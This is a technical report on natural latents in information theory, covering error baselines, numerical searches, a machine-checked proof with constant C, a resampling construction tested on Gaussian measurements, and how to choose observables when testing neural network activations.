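Lorell was not sure whether to adopt the new Jensen–Shannon measure throughout. The translation theorem uses conditional entropies, which a small Jensen–Shannon error does not directly bound. With the repair, the claim about resampling held, but the original conjecture remained open.

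### Two latents that are always available

For any pair of observables, a constant or a copy of one observable can serve as the latent, so a useful theorem or measurement has to improve on both. A constant has no uncertainty but explains none of the dependence between the observables, so its only error is the full mutual information I(X1;X2).

A copy of X1 is a perfect mediator, so its only error is the uncertainty that X2 leaves about it, H(X1|X2). Copying X2 instead leaves an error of H(X2|X1). We can therefore always find a deterministic latent whose total error is at most

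min[ I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1) ]

The constant has low error when the observables are nearly independent, and a copy has low error when one observable nearly determines the other. Neither corresponds to anything a person would call a concept. In the two-patch world, the constant's total error is 0.32 bits, which is lower than both the deterministic total (0.94 bits) and the stochastic total (0.42 bits) for the bicycle's colour.

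Any reported score should therefore come with these two baselines. If a researcher finds a latent over two blocks of activations with a total error of 0.3 bits, and the blocks share only 0.3 bits of information, she could have matched that score without looking at the network. Copies can be even more misleading. If X1 is one layer of an ordinary classifier and X2 is the next, X1 determines X2 exactly, so a copy of X2 is a natural latent with zero error.

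The baselines are sometimes easy to beat. A comment on Harwood and Gillen (2026), *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, describes two strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are an exact natural latent, while the constant and a copy of either string each have an error of k bits.

### Searching small distributions

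While the conjecture was open, Harwood and Gillen looked for counterexamples by computer. They scored each latent by the sum of its three errors. For a given joint distribution of X1 and X2, an optimiser adjusted the probabilities P[Λ|X1,X2] to find the lowest score for a stochastic latent and the lowest score for a deterministic one. A distribution on which the deterministic score was hundreds of times larger than the stochastic score would have cast serious doubt on the conjecture.

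In the main family of distributions tested, two binary observables were each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a single parameter set how often they agreed. The lowest deterministic score followed the formula min[I(X1;X2), H(X2|X1)] very closely. The optimiser returned a copy of one observable when the two were strongly correlated and a constant when they were not. The score followed the formula less closely when the observables were far from evenly balanced between 0 and 1.

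The worst ratio in this family was 1.818. It occurs when the observables disagree about 11% of the time. At that rate, the constant and the copy both have a total error of about 0.50 bits, while the best stochastic latent has about 0.275 bits. That latent takes the observables' shared value with 95% probability when they agree, and either value with equal probability when they disagree. When the observables disagree more than a quarter of the time, no latent, stochastic or deterministic, has a lower error than the constant.

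Harwood and Gillen came close to proving the result for this family. They derived a formula for the best stochastic latent and showed that any small change to it makes the score worse, but they did not rule out that a larger change could improve it.

A numerical search also covered distributions over two observables with three values each. An outer loop proposed 3×3 tables of probabilities using Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next. For each table, an inner loop looked for the best noisy latent and the best deterministic one. The largest ratios between their scores, from the worst tables found, clustered around 1.79. This ratio is not an error in bits, and it doesn't measure how often good natural latents exist.

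The inner loop often got stuck in *local optima*, latents that no small change improves even though a much better one exists. A few larger ratios turned out to result from this. Getting stuck can also hide a bad case, because missing the best stochastic latent makes the ratio look too small. The 3×3 search must have missed the worst case, since setting the probabilities in the third row and column to zero reproduces the 2×2 table whose ratio is 1.818.

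Evidence of this sort was misleading for the resampling theorem. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* included a numerical search in which resampling never increased the error by more than a factor of about eight, but the true factor has no upper limit. The optimiser had found some real counterexamples, which Wentworth and Lorell attributed to numerical error. Gillen spent a full day looking for a bug before he believed his own result.

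Searches over tiny tables can disprove a proposed constant, and their repeated failure to find a large ratio made the conjecture more believable, but they can't establish a bound for every table. A block of eight activations, each rounded to 16 levels, has more than four billion possible values, and a search over nine cells gives little idea of what an optimiser would find there. The searches also started from known distributions that the experimenters chose, so they provide no evidence about whether trained networks contain natural latents.

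### The machine-checked proof

On 11 August 2026, Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, announced a new proof of the conjecture. It covers any two observables with finitely many values. For any latent Λ, there is a function Γ of the observables such that

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C · [ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) ]

with C = 1771. The same C works for every distribution and for observables with any finite number of values. Lorell had spent about a month using language models to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every logical step. He did not write it out in prose, and he still hoped for a constructive version that would show how to find Γ.

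A proof checked by Lean can still be misleading if the formal statement differs from the intended one. Here the evidence that they match is fairly strong. Before the announcement, a commenter had written his own formal version of the conjecture without using AI, and he later adapted Lorell's files to prove it. He also ran the result through a stricter checker. Another reader examined the main statement and its definitions and found them correct. Nobody in the discussion raised an objection that still stands.

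One contributor wanted a stronger result, in which Γ has no more mediation error than Λ and only the redundancy errors may grow. That version is false, and another reader posted a counterexample from Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5 that works in the two-patch world. Let Λ be a copy of X1 with probability 1% and a blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 0.317 bits, slightly less than the constant's 0.32, and its redundancy errors total only 0.007 bits. The constant narrowly fails the requirement on mediation error, and every other function of the patches has redundancy errors of at least 0.68 bits, about 100 times Λ's. This factor grows without limit as the copy becomes rarer. Allowing Γ even slightly more mediation error than Λ removes the problem, because the constant then qualifies once the copy is rare enough.

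Within about two weeks, contributors reported Lean proofs that reduced C from 1771 to 698 and then to 96. One of them also extended the theorem to any number of observables, for both strong and weak redundancy, with a constant that depends on that number. The same contributor reported a proof that C must be at least 1.948. Lorell's experiments had suggested a true value of about 1.84, so they had also missed the worst distributions.

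The size of C affects how useful the theorem is for measurement. The full bias of the coin has a stochastic total of 1 bit over the two batches, so with C = 96 the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total of at most 96 bits. A constant latent has a total of 3.9 bits, and the first four digits of the bias have a total of 1.6 bits. The guarantee improves on these baselines only if the stochastic total is less than 1/96 of the smallest one. If C is close to 2, a researcher who finds a good stochastic latent can expect a useful deterministic one. Until that is shown, she has to look for a deterministic latent herself and measure its errors directly.

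## Computing a latent when the distribution is known

Each example so far started with a candidate latent, such as a colour or a bias. A researcher studying a network may not have a candidate, but she could calculate one if she knew the full distribution over the observables. Wentworth and Lorell give a method for this, with a guarantee.

### Redrawing every observable

An older form of the idea appears in *What is it that makes the concept of “pencil” a good abstraction?*, where the observables are a large set of genomes. We throw out one genome and draw a replacement from the distribution that the other genomes imply. A sequence that all the genomes share comes back unchanged, while a mutation that 10% of them carry comes back about 10% of the time. After we repeat this many times with randomly chosen genomes, only the highly redundant information should survive.

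However, if every combination of values is possible, repeated replacements eventually erase all information about the original values. In the two-patch world, a patch redrawn from the other one matches it only 82% of the time, and after ten alternating redraws almost no information about the original colour remains.

The newer recipe redraws every observable once, all at the same time. For each i, we draw a new value X′i from P[Xi|X−i], where X−i denotes the original values of the other observables. The draws are independent given X. The latent is the list of new values, X′ = (X′1, ..., X′n).

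Suppose X1, X2 and X3 are three blocks of 500 rolls of the same biased die. To get X′1, we draw a bias from its posterior distribution given the 1000 rolls in X2 and X3, then simulate 500 new rolls with that bias. We do the same for X′2 and X′3, drawing a new bias each time. The result is a list of 1500 simulated rolls.

This latent is large, but nearly all the information it carries about the original rolls is about the die's bias. Each block of real rolls reflects the bias, which all the blocks share, and its own noise. The other two blocks determine the bias quite precisely, so redrawing a block preserves the information about the bias and replaces the noise.

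### What the guarantee covers

There is usually no single best approximate natural latent, because one latent may have a lower mediation error and another a lower redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell therefore compare X′ with every possible latent. If any latent Λ has a mediation error of ε_med and a strong, stochastic redundancy error of ε_red, then the strong redundancy error of X′ is at most

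9ε_med + 7ε_red

They call X′ *competitively optimal*, meaning that it may be worse than the best latent, but only by a bounded factor. So if X′ has a large error, no latent over those observables can have very small errors.

The bound covers only redundancy because, for X′, a small redundancy error implies a small mediation error. The proof is short. Since we drew X′j from the distribution of Xj given the others, X′j and Xj have exactly the same joint distribution with X−j. We can therefore swap one for the other in the second line:

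I(X−j;X′|Xj) = H(X−j|Xj) − H(X−j|Xj,X′)

= H(X−j|X′j) − H(X−j|Xj,X′)

≥ H(X−j|X′) − H(X−j|Xj,X′) = I(Xj;X−j|X′)

The inequality holds because knowing all of X′ leaves no more uncertainty than knowing X′j alone. The first expression is the redundancy error of X′ for Xj, and the last is the dependence between Xj and the other observables that remains after conditioning on X′.

Bounding the redundancy error takes more work. Suppose three observables have a good natural latent Λ. Any one observable, say X1, gives nearly all the information about Λ that the others could give, and Λ explains nearly everything that X2 and X3 share. So X2 and X3 are nearly independent given X1, with at most ε_med + ε_red bits of dependence. The same is true of X2 and X′3, because X′3 has the same joint distribution with X1 and X2 as X3 does. Any two observables therefore give nearly all the information about X′ that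 the three give together. Wentworth and Lorell use this to show that Λ explains nearly all the dependence between X and X′. Since any one observable gives nearly all the information about Λ that the three give together, it also gives nearly all their information about X′.

The argument needs at least three observables because it uses one to explain the dependence between two others. Wentworth and Lorell expected the result to hold for two observables as well, probably with smaller factors, but had no proof.

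The theorem about X′ does not share the mistake that Harwood and Gillen later found in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. That post resampled the latent, and its proof failed to bound how far this changed the latent's joint distribution with the observables. The theorem resamples the observables instead, and each swap in its proof exchanges variables with identical joint distributions, so no bound is needed and the smoke-detector example does not affect it.

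We can also check the theorem by rewriting the steps with the chain rule for mutual information. Any two of the three observables leave out at most 2(ε_med + ε_red) bits about X′. Using this bound once for each observable contributes 6ε_med + 6ε_red, the mediation error of Λ adds another 2ε_med, and the last step adds ε_red. The total is 8ε_med + 7ε_red, slightly below the published bound.

### Twenty-four noisy measurements

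Wentworth and Lorell tested the construction on normal distributions, for which every conditional distribution has an explicit formula. Their code takes the covariance matrix of the observables and returns the covariances that define X′.

In their test, θ is a standard normal variable, and the observables are 24 measurements of it, Xi = θ + αZi, where the Zi are independent standard normal noise and α = 0.5. The measurements are independent given θ, so θ is an exact mediator. The code calculates X′ from the distribution of the measurements alone. The table gives the stochastic errors in bits.

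| Condition | θ | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Strong redundancy (one measurement) | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Weak redundancy (23 measurements) | 0.0304 | 0.0301 |

X′ is almost as good a mediator as θ and has slightly lower redundancy errors.

The values for θ are easy to derive by hand. The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance. Before any measurements, θ has a precision of 1, and each measurement adds 1/α² = 4. The precision is therefore 5 after one measurement, 93 after 23 and 97 after all 24. For a normal variable, raising the precision by a factor of r removes ½ log2 r bits of uncertainty. This gives:

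- strong redundancy: ½ log2(97/5) = 2.139 bits
- weak redundancy: ½ log2(97/93) = 0.0304 bits

The weak redundancy error of X′ also has a simple formula. Each redrawn measurement depends on every original measurement except its own, with a weight of 4/93. Changing one original measurement therefore affects 23 of the new ones, and the error is ½ log2(1 + 23 × (4/93)²) = 0.0301 bits, which matches the code's result.

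The published bound on the strong redundancy error of X′ is 7 × 2.139, or about 15 bits, and the actual error of 2.131 bits is far below it. The test, which used no neural network, shows that the code's results agree with the bounds for one family of distributions where a good latent was already known.

Wentworth and Lorell also use the result in reverse, to rule out any latent for which 9ε_med + 7ε_red is below 2.13 bits. An exact mediator would then need a redundancy error of at least 0.30 bits, about a seventh of the error for θ. But the steps above are for three observables. Extending them directly to 24 gives factors of more than 500, so the resulting bound would rule out almost nothing.

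Grouping the measurements into three blocks of eight avoids this problem. The strong redundancy error, calculated similarly, is then 0.78 bits for θ and 0.75 bits for X′. The published bound rules out any exact mediator with an error below about 0.11 bits. A latent with an error several times smaller than θ's could still exist, so the guarantee is more useful for showing that no excellent latent exists than for finding the best one.

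### Larger blocks and less noise

An error of 2.1 bits is large compared with the ½ log2 5, or 1.2 bits, that one measurement provides about θ. The other 23 measurements would add nearly twice that amount. Wentworth and Lorell recommend chunking because it tightens their bounds, but here it also reduces the error itself.

The next table divides the same 24 measurements into blocks of equal size. The figures follow from the set-up by arithmetic; Wentworth and Lorell did not report them. The last column gives the total dependence among the blocks, which is also the total error of a constant latent.

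| Number of blocks | Measurements in each | Redundancy error per block | Sum of errors for θ | Dependence among blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 2.14 | 51.3 | 24.6 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.72 | 20.6 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.26 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.78 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.49 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

With 24 separate measurements, the errors of θ add up to twice the constant's error. With six blocks, θ has a slightly lower total error than the constant. With two halves, each half leaves out ½ log2(97/49), or about 0.49 bits, while the halves share about 2.31 bits. The variable and the data are the same in every row, so a reported error is hard to interpret without the block size. Chunking also weakens the claim, since with two halves we estimate θ from a block of twelve measurements rather than from any single one.

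More precise measurements might seem like another way to reduce the error. Wentworth and Lorell describe θ as having strong redundancy when α is relatively small. Measured in bits, however, the error goes the other way. For a single measurement it is

½ log2((24 + α²)/(1 + α²))

The error is 1.24 bits when α = 2, 2.14 bits when α = 0.5 and 2.286 bits when α = 0.1. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the error rises towards ½ log2 24, or about 2.292 bits. With very little noise, a single measurement gives θ to many decimal places, but averaging all 24 still narrows the estimate by a factor of √24. When a latent is continuous, this extra precision always provides more information about it.

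The same thing happens with the two halves, whose errors approach 0.5 bits each. A researcher who required an error below 0.1 bits would therefore reject θ however precise the measurements became. But the information the halves share grows by about one bit each time the noise is halved, from 2.31 bits at α = 0.5 to 4.62 bits at α = 0.1. Less noise therefore makes the error smaller as a proportion of the shared information. It also makes any fixed set of leading digits easier to read from a single measurement. For real-valued latents, it makes more sense to compare the error with the shared information, or to round the latent first, than to apply a fixed threshold in bits.

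### How much a latent should contain

The resampling construction produces one latent from a given distribution. Another approach is to search many latents for one with low errors. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, a post by Daniel C, shows that for latents of a given entropy, this search has a single quantity to maximize, the sum of the latent's mutual information with each observable.

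The *total correlation* of the observables, TC(X), is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. It is the mediation error of a constant. If Λ is a deterministic function of X, both errors depend on the same sum of mutual informations:

mediation error = TC(X) + H(Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ)

sum of redundancy errors = n·H(Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ)

TC(X) and n are fixed. If we also fix H(Λ), each extra bit in Σ I(Xi;Λ) removes one bit from the mediation error and one bit from the total redundancy error. A good latent of a given size is therefore as informative as possible about each observable separately. Information that several observables share counts several times in the sum, so maximising the sum favours shared information.

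We can check the formulas on the two-patch world, where TC(X) is 0.32 bits. A latent that copies X1 has an entropy of 1 bit and provides 1 bit of information about X1 and 0.32 bits about X2. The formulas give a mediation error of 0 and a total redundancy error of 0.68 bits. A latent that indicates whether the patches match has an entropy of 0.68 bits and provides no information about either patch alone, so its mediation error is 1 bit and its total redundancy error is 1.36 bits. Calculating the errors directly gives the same values.

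The formulas do not work for the bicycle's colour, because the patches do not fully determine it. They would overstate the colour's mediation error by H(Λ|X), giving 0.26 bits when the true value is zero. A researcher who maximises the sum over noisy latents would have to replace H(Λ) with I(X;Λ) in the mediation formula, but could keep the deterministic redundancy formula.

When this sum is at its maximum, the latent's entropy controls the remaining trade-off. A latent with higher entropy can explain more of the dependence among the observables, but it is harder to recover from any one of them. The same trade-off arises when choosing how many leading digits of the coin's bias to keep.

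Daniel C also describes where the trade-off begins and ends. We can add information to a latent without creating any redundancy error until its entropy reaches that of the largest exact redund. We can remove information without creating any mediation error until its entropy falls to that of the smallest exact mediator. The two conditions trade off only between these entropies, and a natural latent exists when the two entropies are equal.

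The post then argues that the mediator with the least entropy is a minimal mediator, meaning one that every other mediator determines, but its proof assumes that a minimal mediator exists. When one does, the result is useful because searching for low entropy is easier than comparing a latent with every mediator. However, a minimal mediator need not exist. In the two-patch world, copies of X1 and X2 are both exact mediators with 1 bit of entropy, yet each leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the other. With two observables, a minimal mediator has to be determined by X1 alone and by X2 alone, so it exists only when a natural latent does. The corresponding claim, that the exact redund with the most entropy determines all the others, needs no such assumption because combining two exact redunds always gives another exact redund.

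Lorell's machine-checked proof guarantees a deterministic replacement for a noisy latent, and this approach could help to find one. Daniel C suggests looking for a function of the observables whose entropy equals I(X;Λ) and making the sum as large as possible. If the replacement preserved the information that Λ has about X1, about X2 and about the pair, it would have the same mediation error as Λ, and its deterministic redundancy errors would equal Λ's stochastic ones. Often no function meets these requirements exactly. In the two-patch world, the colour carries 0.74 bits about the patches, but the nearest entropies that a function of the patches can have are 0.68 and 0.86 bits. The search therefore doesn't guarantee how good the replacement will be.

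### Training a network to find the latent

A reader of an early post on natural latents proposed training a neural network to find a latent Λ. The network would take in variables that people already understand, such as a simulated magnet or pictures of cats, and output Λ. Its training loss would be the mediation error plus a penalty on the information in Λ. Researchers could then check whether separately trained networks found the same latent, and whether it matched the one used in human science.

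The size of the penalty matters more than the proposal suggests. With no penalty, the network could copy its input. For deterministic latents, Daniel C's formulas give the right penalty, (n − 1)/2 times H(Λ), which makes the loss rank latents in the same order as the sum of their mediation and redundancy errors. With two observables, the weight is one half. If the weight were one tenth in the two-patch world, a copy of one patch would have a lower loss than a constant (0.1 against 0.32), even though the constant has the lower total error.

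The loss also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the distribution of the inputs for each value of Λ. The reader thought this might mean going through the whole dataset at every step, and suggested using samples for larger problems. The proposal included no results. Its network is trained to find a latent in its inputs, so success would not show that a network trained for another purpose contains the same latent.

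*Correlation Explanation* (CorEx), a related machine learning method introduced by Ver Steeg and Galstyan, searches for latent factors that explain as much as possible of the total correlation in a dataset. In the notation used here, it tries to maximize TC(X) − TC(X|Λ), where TC(X|Λ) is the mediation error. The method needs no labels, and the computation it needs grows linearly with the number of variables. It can also build a hierarchy in which later factors explain the correlations among earlier ones. Ver Steeg and Galstyan report that it found meaningful structure in several kinds of data, including personality tests.

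*Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation* (Ver Steeg, 2017) traces the motivation for CorEx to Horace Barlow's 1961 suggestion that brains learn without supervision by using redundancy in what they sense. *Redundancy* there means dependence among the observables, not the natural latent condition of the same name. CorEx rewards a latent for explaining dependence but does not directly require it to be recoverable from every variable. In the two-patch world, the colour alone explains all 0.32 bits of dependence, and so does a copy of either patch, so the objective scores them equally.

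*Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (Kerby, White and Moon, 2024) also applies a version of CorEx to the units inside neural networks. It first groups data points that lie close together and then fits latent factors within each group, because the relations among variables can differ across the data. A factor that explains most of the dependence among a network's units is a good candidate for a mediator. To find out whether it is a natural latent, a researcher would still have to measure how well each unit, or block of units, determines it.

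## Which quantities in a network are the observables and which is the latent

The resampling construction needs the full distribution over the observables, which nobody has for a trained network. Wentworth expects most tests to start from a candidate latent instead. A reader of *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, the post that introduced the construction, asked how to find natural latents in Llama, a language model. Wentworth replied that the typical procedure would be to find some internal signal by any method, then check the conditions "over some choice of variables", which he did not specify.

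At least four choices are possible:

- The observables are parts of the data, such as patches of a photograph, and the latent is an activation.
- The observables are units, or positions in a text, within a single layer.
- The observables are different layers of one network.
- The observables are layers of different networks that receive the same inputs.

If the observables are not parts of the data, the researcher is treating the network itself as the physical system, much as one would treat a gas. In the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell suggest that natural latents might be relevant to networks viewed this way. They do not think this answers their main question of how a network represents the structure of its environment.

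Another reader asked whether the checks would be statistical or would follow from the network's mechanism. The reply was that this is a big open question. Part of the answer follows from the network's architecture, because for each choice of observables, some variable passes one or both conditions no matter what the network has learned. A test has to exclude that variable before a pass can be evidence about what the network has learned.

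### Image patches and an activation

Image patches are the closest choice to Wentworth and Lorell's examples. The observables X1, ..., Xn are patches that together make up a photograph, and the latent Λ is an activation, such as the bicycle number. If Λ satisfies the natural latent conditions, the translation theorem applies to it directly.

An ordinary network computes Λ from the photograph without any randomness, so H(Λ|X) = 0. The identity that connects the two forms of redundancy then becomes

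H(Λ|Xi) = I(Λ;X−i|Xi)

The stochastic test is therefore no easier to pass than the deterministic one, and its error grows in the same way under finer rounding. The stochastic error settles at a finite value only if something outside the observables affects Λ, such as added noise or pixels that belong to no patch.

The conditions can hold automatically on a small dataset. Suppose a researcher has 1024 photographs and treats them as the only possible ones. A patch can take so many values that no two photographs will share the same patch, except where it shows blank sky or wall. Each patch then identifies its photograph, and so determines every activation in the network. All the redundancy errors are zero, and the photograph's number in the list is an exact natural latent with 10 bits of entropy. To avoid this, the researcher has to estimate the errors for photographs outside the collection,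 which is a separate problem.

A whole layer can pass mediation automatically too. If the layer gives a different vector for every photograph, it determines all the patches, so they are independent given the layer. In an image generator, the layer comes before the picture, but its activations still determine every patch if the later steps add no noise. For a whole layer, then, only redundancy is a real test, while a single direction can fail either condition.

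Requiring redundancy over patches also rules out many things that people care about. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's paper observed that typical sensors do not come close to determining some of these things. For example, no small patch of a photograph shows whether a bicycle is stolen, so if a network estimated this from the whole scene, its estimate would probably fail the redundancy condition.

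### Units in one layer

Now let the observables be the units Y1, ..., Yn of one layer, and let Z be the activations of the layer before it. Each unit is a function of Z, so nothing about the units is uncertain once we know Z. The mediation error of Z is

Σ H(Yi|Z) − H(Y|Z) = 0 − 0 = 0

If we add independent noise to each unit, the two terms become nonzero but stay equal. The previous layer is therefore an exact mediator in any network, trained or not. It usually fails redundancy badly, because a single unit carries little information about that whole layer.

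*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence of redundancy between the units in a network's last hidden layer. In ResNet50, an image classifier, linear probes trained on a random 20% of these units came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Different random subsets of the same size performed almost equally well.

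The number of units needed depends on the task. To reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy, the probes needed 10% of ResNet50's units for the ten classes of CIFAR10, but 80% for a set of 102 kinds of flower. A variable is redundant over two separate blocks only if each block is enough to predict it. By this standard, two random blocks could each predict the CIFAR10 class, but the layer is too small for two such blocks to each predict the kind of flower.

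These results are accuracies and don't give either error in bits, but they suggest that the class would fail mediation. Nanda and colleagues found that k random units did about as well as the k directions along which the activations vary most. If every large block captures most of the layer's variation, two blocks probably share far more information than just the class.

Some redundancy comes from the network's design and training rather than from the photographs. Redundancy fell when Nanda and colleagues retrained a network with a narrower last layer, and it rose with adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to cause mistakes. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning* (2022) reports that dropout, which switches off random units during training, also increased redundancy in its small networks. In the extreme case, two units with identical incoming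 weights have the same activation on every input, and that activation is an exact natural latent over the two units, whatever it represents.

Testing units in pairs can miss dependence altogether, for example when two units hold independent fair bits and a third holds their parity. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) makes the related point that pairwise measures cannot distinguish information that several neurons repeat from information they carry only in combination.

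### Positions in a language model

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer holds one vector per token. In a *transformer*, the standard design, a step called *attention* updates each vector by adding a weighted mix of the vectors at other positions. In models that generate text one token at a time, attention draws only on earlier positions.

Attention can create redundancy that the text lacked. Suppose a text has two tokens, T1 and T2, which are independent fair bits. They share no information, so their only natural latent is a constant. Suppose attention then leaves T1 at the first position and puts T2 + T1/2 at the second. The second position can hold 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5, and each value determines both bits. T1 is therefore an exact natural latent over the two positions, with 1 bit of entropy.

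The same thing happens on a much larger scale in real models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard transformers of this kind, different prompts almost surely give different final vectors at the last position. Their proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is *real-analytic*, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near any point. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. It is not zero everywhere, because some choice of weights separates the prompts, so random initial weights avoid collisions with probability one. That probability stays at one after any finite number of training steps, because gradient descent cannot concentrate any of the probability on a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and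 colleagues also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models.

Let Vs and Vt be the final vectors at an earlier and a later position in the same text. Vt identifies every token up to its own position, so it determines Vs:

H(Vs|Vt) = 0 and I(Vs;Vt|Vs) = 0

A copy of the earlier vector is therefore an exact natural latent over the two positions. This holds for any text, including a random string of tokens.

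Conditional entropy doesn't measure how hard it is to compute one vector from another. Nikolaou and colleagues can reconstruct a prompt efficiently from the vectors at all its positions, by trying possible tokens at each position in turn. They leave finding an efficient method that uses only the last vector for future work. A probe might therefore recover very little of the earlier vector from the later one, even though the conditional entropy is zero.

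The theorem has exceptions, including *quantisation*, which rounds a network's numbers to a few levels. But rounding the activations is unlikely to remove the automatic pass, because even with two levels each, a vector of 512 numbers has 2^512 possible values, more than enough to keep any realistic set of prompts distinct.

A safer approach is to run the model separately on each of two passages from the same article. Attention then cannot copy anything between them. If V1 and V2 are the resulting activations and X1 and X2 are the passages, the standard rules of information theory give

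I(V1;V2|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) and H(Λ|V1) ≥ H(Λ|X1)

If Λ is redundant over the activations, it is also redundant over the passages. A latent that mediates between the passages also mediates between the activations, but the converse can fail because the network may have discarded some of what the passages share.

### Layers of one network

A copy of the later of two successive layers is an exact natural latent, as we saw when comparing baselines. Exact natural latents over the same observables are isomorphic, so any other exact natural latent over these observables carries the same information as the later layer.

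This makes the test useless for finding a concept. Suppose the later layer, X2, determines the bicycle's colour, C. The earlier layer, X1, then determines it as well, so the colour passes redundancy exactly. But X1 also determines everything else in X2, which gives a mediation error of

I(X1;X2|C) = H(X2|C)

If the later layer carries 30 bits after rounding and the colour is 1 bit, the mediation error is 29 bits. The colour fails the mediation condition because the layer contains other information, while a copy of the entire layer passes.

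Using three layers makes the test only slightly harder to pass. A copy of the last layer is still redundant, since each layer determines it. Its mediation error is H(X2|X3), the information in the middle layer that is missing from the last. If the layers lose no information, the copy passes again.

Noise between layers would make the question more interesting. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a *Markov chain*, a process in which each state depends only on the one before. If part of the state stays the same over many steps while the rest gets scrambled, the unchanged part is an approximate natural latent between the first state and a much later one.

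Suppose each layer of a network holds two bits. The first bit never changes, and the second flips with probability 0.1 at each layer. As the latent, the first bit has no redundancy error. Its mediation error is 0.53 bits for neighbouring layers but only 0.008 bits for layers ten steps apart, because after ten layers the second bit is almost independent of its earlier value. In a real network, a similar result would identify information that survives many noisy layers. Ordinary networks have no noise between layers, so a researcher would have to add some, and the result would depend on the amount.

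### Two networks on the same inputs

Comparing networks looks like a direct test of whether they learn the same concepts. The observables are V1, a layer of one network, and V2, a layer of another, and both networks receive the same photograph S. If each layer gives a different vector for every photograph, then

H(S|V1) = H(S|V2) = 0

Once we know S, both vectors are fixed, so S is also an exact mediator. The identity of the photograph is therefore an exact natural latent, even if the networks have no concept in common. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies the same for the prompt when the observables are final vectors from two language models, even if the models were trained on unrelated texts or not trained at all.

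The colour again fails the mediation condition. Suppose there are 1024 equally likely photographs and half of them show red bicycles. Knowing the colour leaves 512 possibilities. The activations of either network determine the exact photograph, so the two networks still share 9 bits of information given the colour.

Layers near a classifier's output may discard the photograph's identity, but they can still pass the test because both networks learned the same task. If two networks trained on the same labels always make the same prediction, the predicted label is an exact natural latent of their rounded outputs. We could have found out that both networks learned the task by comparing their predictions.

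One remedy is to give the networks different photographs of the same bicycle. Neither layer is then enough to identify the other network's photograph, and the layers share only what the photographs have in common. Mediation still requires the latent to include everything the photographs share, such as the shape of the frame and perhaps the garage behind the bicycle.

In the translation theorem, by contrast, the two networks are Alice and Bob, their activations are the latents Λ^A and Λ^B, and the observables are parts of the data that both networks model. A researcher who wants to know whether one network's concept translates into another's should therefore test the activations as latents over image patches or text passages. If she uses the layers as observables instead, the theorem gives no guarantee about the two networks' concepts.

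### Rotating a layer and dividing it into blocks

For any choice of observables, the researcher has to decide where one ends and the next begins. Within a layer, that boundary depends on the *basis*, the set of directions that we treat as separate units.

Suppose two units have activations Y1 = θ + N1 and Y2 = θ + N2, where θ is a standard normal signal and N1 and N2 are independent normal noise with variance 0.01. The units share 2.83 bits of information. They are independent given θ, so θ has no mediation error. Given either unit, the other adds about 0.5 bits of information about θ, so θ has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit. Using a constant as the latent instead of θ gives a total error of 2.83 bits.

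Rotating the layer by 45 degrees changes the units to (Y1 + Y2)/√2 and (Y1 − Y2)/√2. The first contains the signal and some noise, and the second contains only noise. They are independent, so there is no dependence for θ to account for, and a constant is an exact natural latent. The rotation is invertible, so it loses no information.

If the next step in the network is a linear map, we can rotate the layer's activations and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing any output, so the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one basis. If a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, a rotation generally does change the output, which is some reason to prefer the original units. Interpretability researchers also have to choose which components to analyse. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller et al., 2024) classifies earlier studies by this choice, which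 includes neurons, attention heads and directions that do not line up with single neurons. In that survey, a mediator is a component through which one part of a computation affects another, which differs from the meaning in this report.

If we treat a whole layer as a single observable, rotating it makes no difference, because mutual information does not change when we transform each variable reversibly. If we instead treat each block of the layer as an observable, we can rotate within a block for the same reason, but mixing two blocks can make a difference. We can also replace the latent with any reversible function of it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge in *The Plan* that the theory constrains what information matters much more than how to represent it.

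Blocks must not overlap. Two random fifths of a 2048-unit layer, drawn independently, share about 82 units. The activations of those units are exactly redundant across the two blocks, whatever they represent.

Separate units can still depend on the same pixels. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, each unit responds to a limited area. With 3-by-3 filters that move one pixel at a time, two neighbouring units in the first layer share six of their nine pixels. In the tenth layer, each unit depends on an area 21 pixels wide, so two units in the same row share no pixels only if they are at least 21 pixels apart. Closer units would be statistically dependent even if the pixels were independent noise.

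More distance between blocks removes this local dependence but, like a larger block size, it weakens the claim.

### Where the randomness comes from

Entropy measures uncertainty, so it requires something that varies. In an ordinary network, only the input varies. Two blocks of units can share information because both respond to the same feature of the input, even if neither passes anything to the other.

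Adding noise also makes the information in a real-valued activation finite, without any rounding. The amount of information still depends on how much noise the researcher adds, since halving the noise adds about one bit. One reasonable choice is the highest noise level that leaves the network's accuracy almost unchanged.

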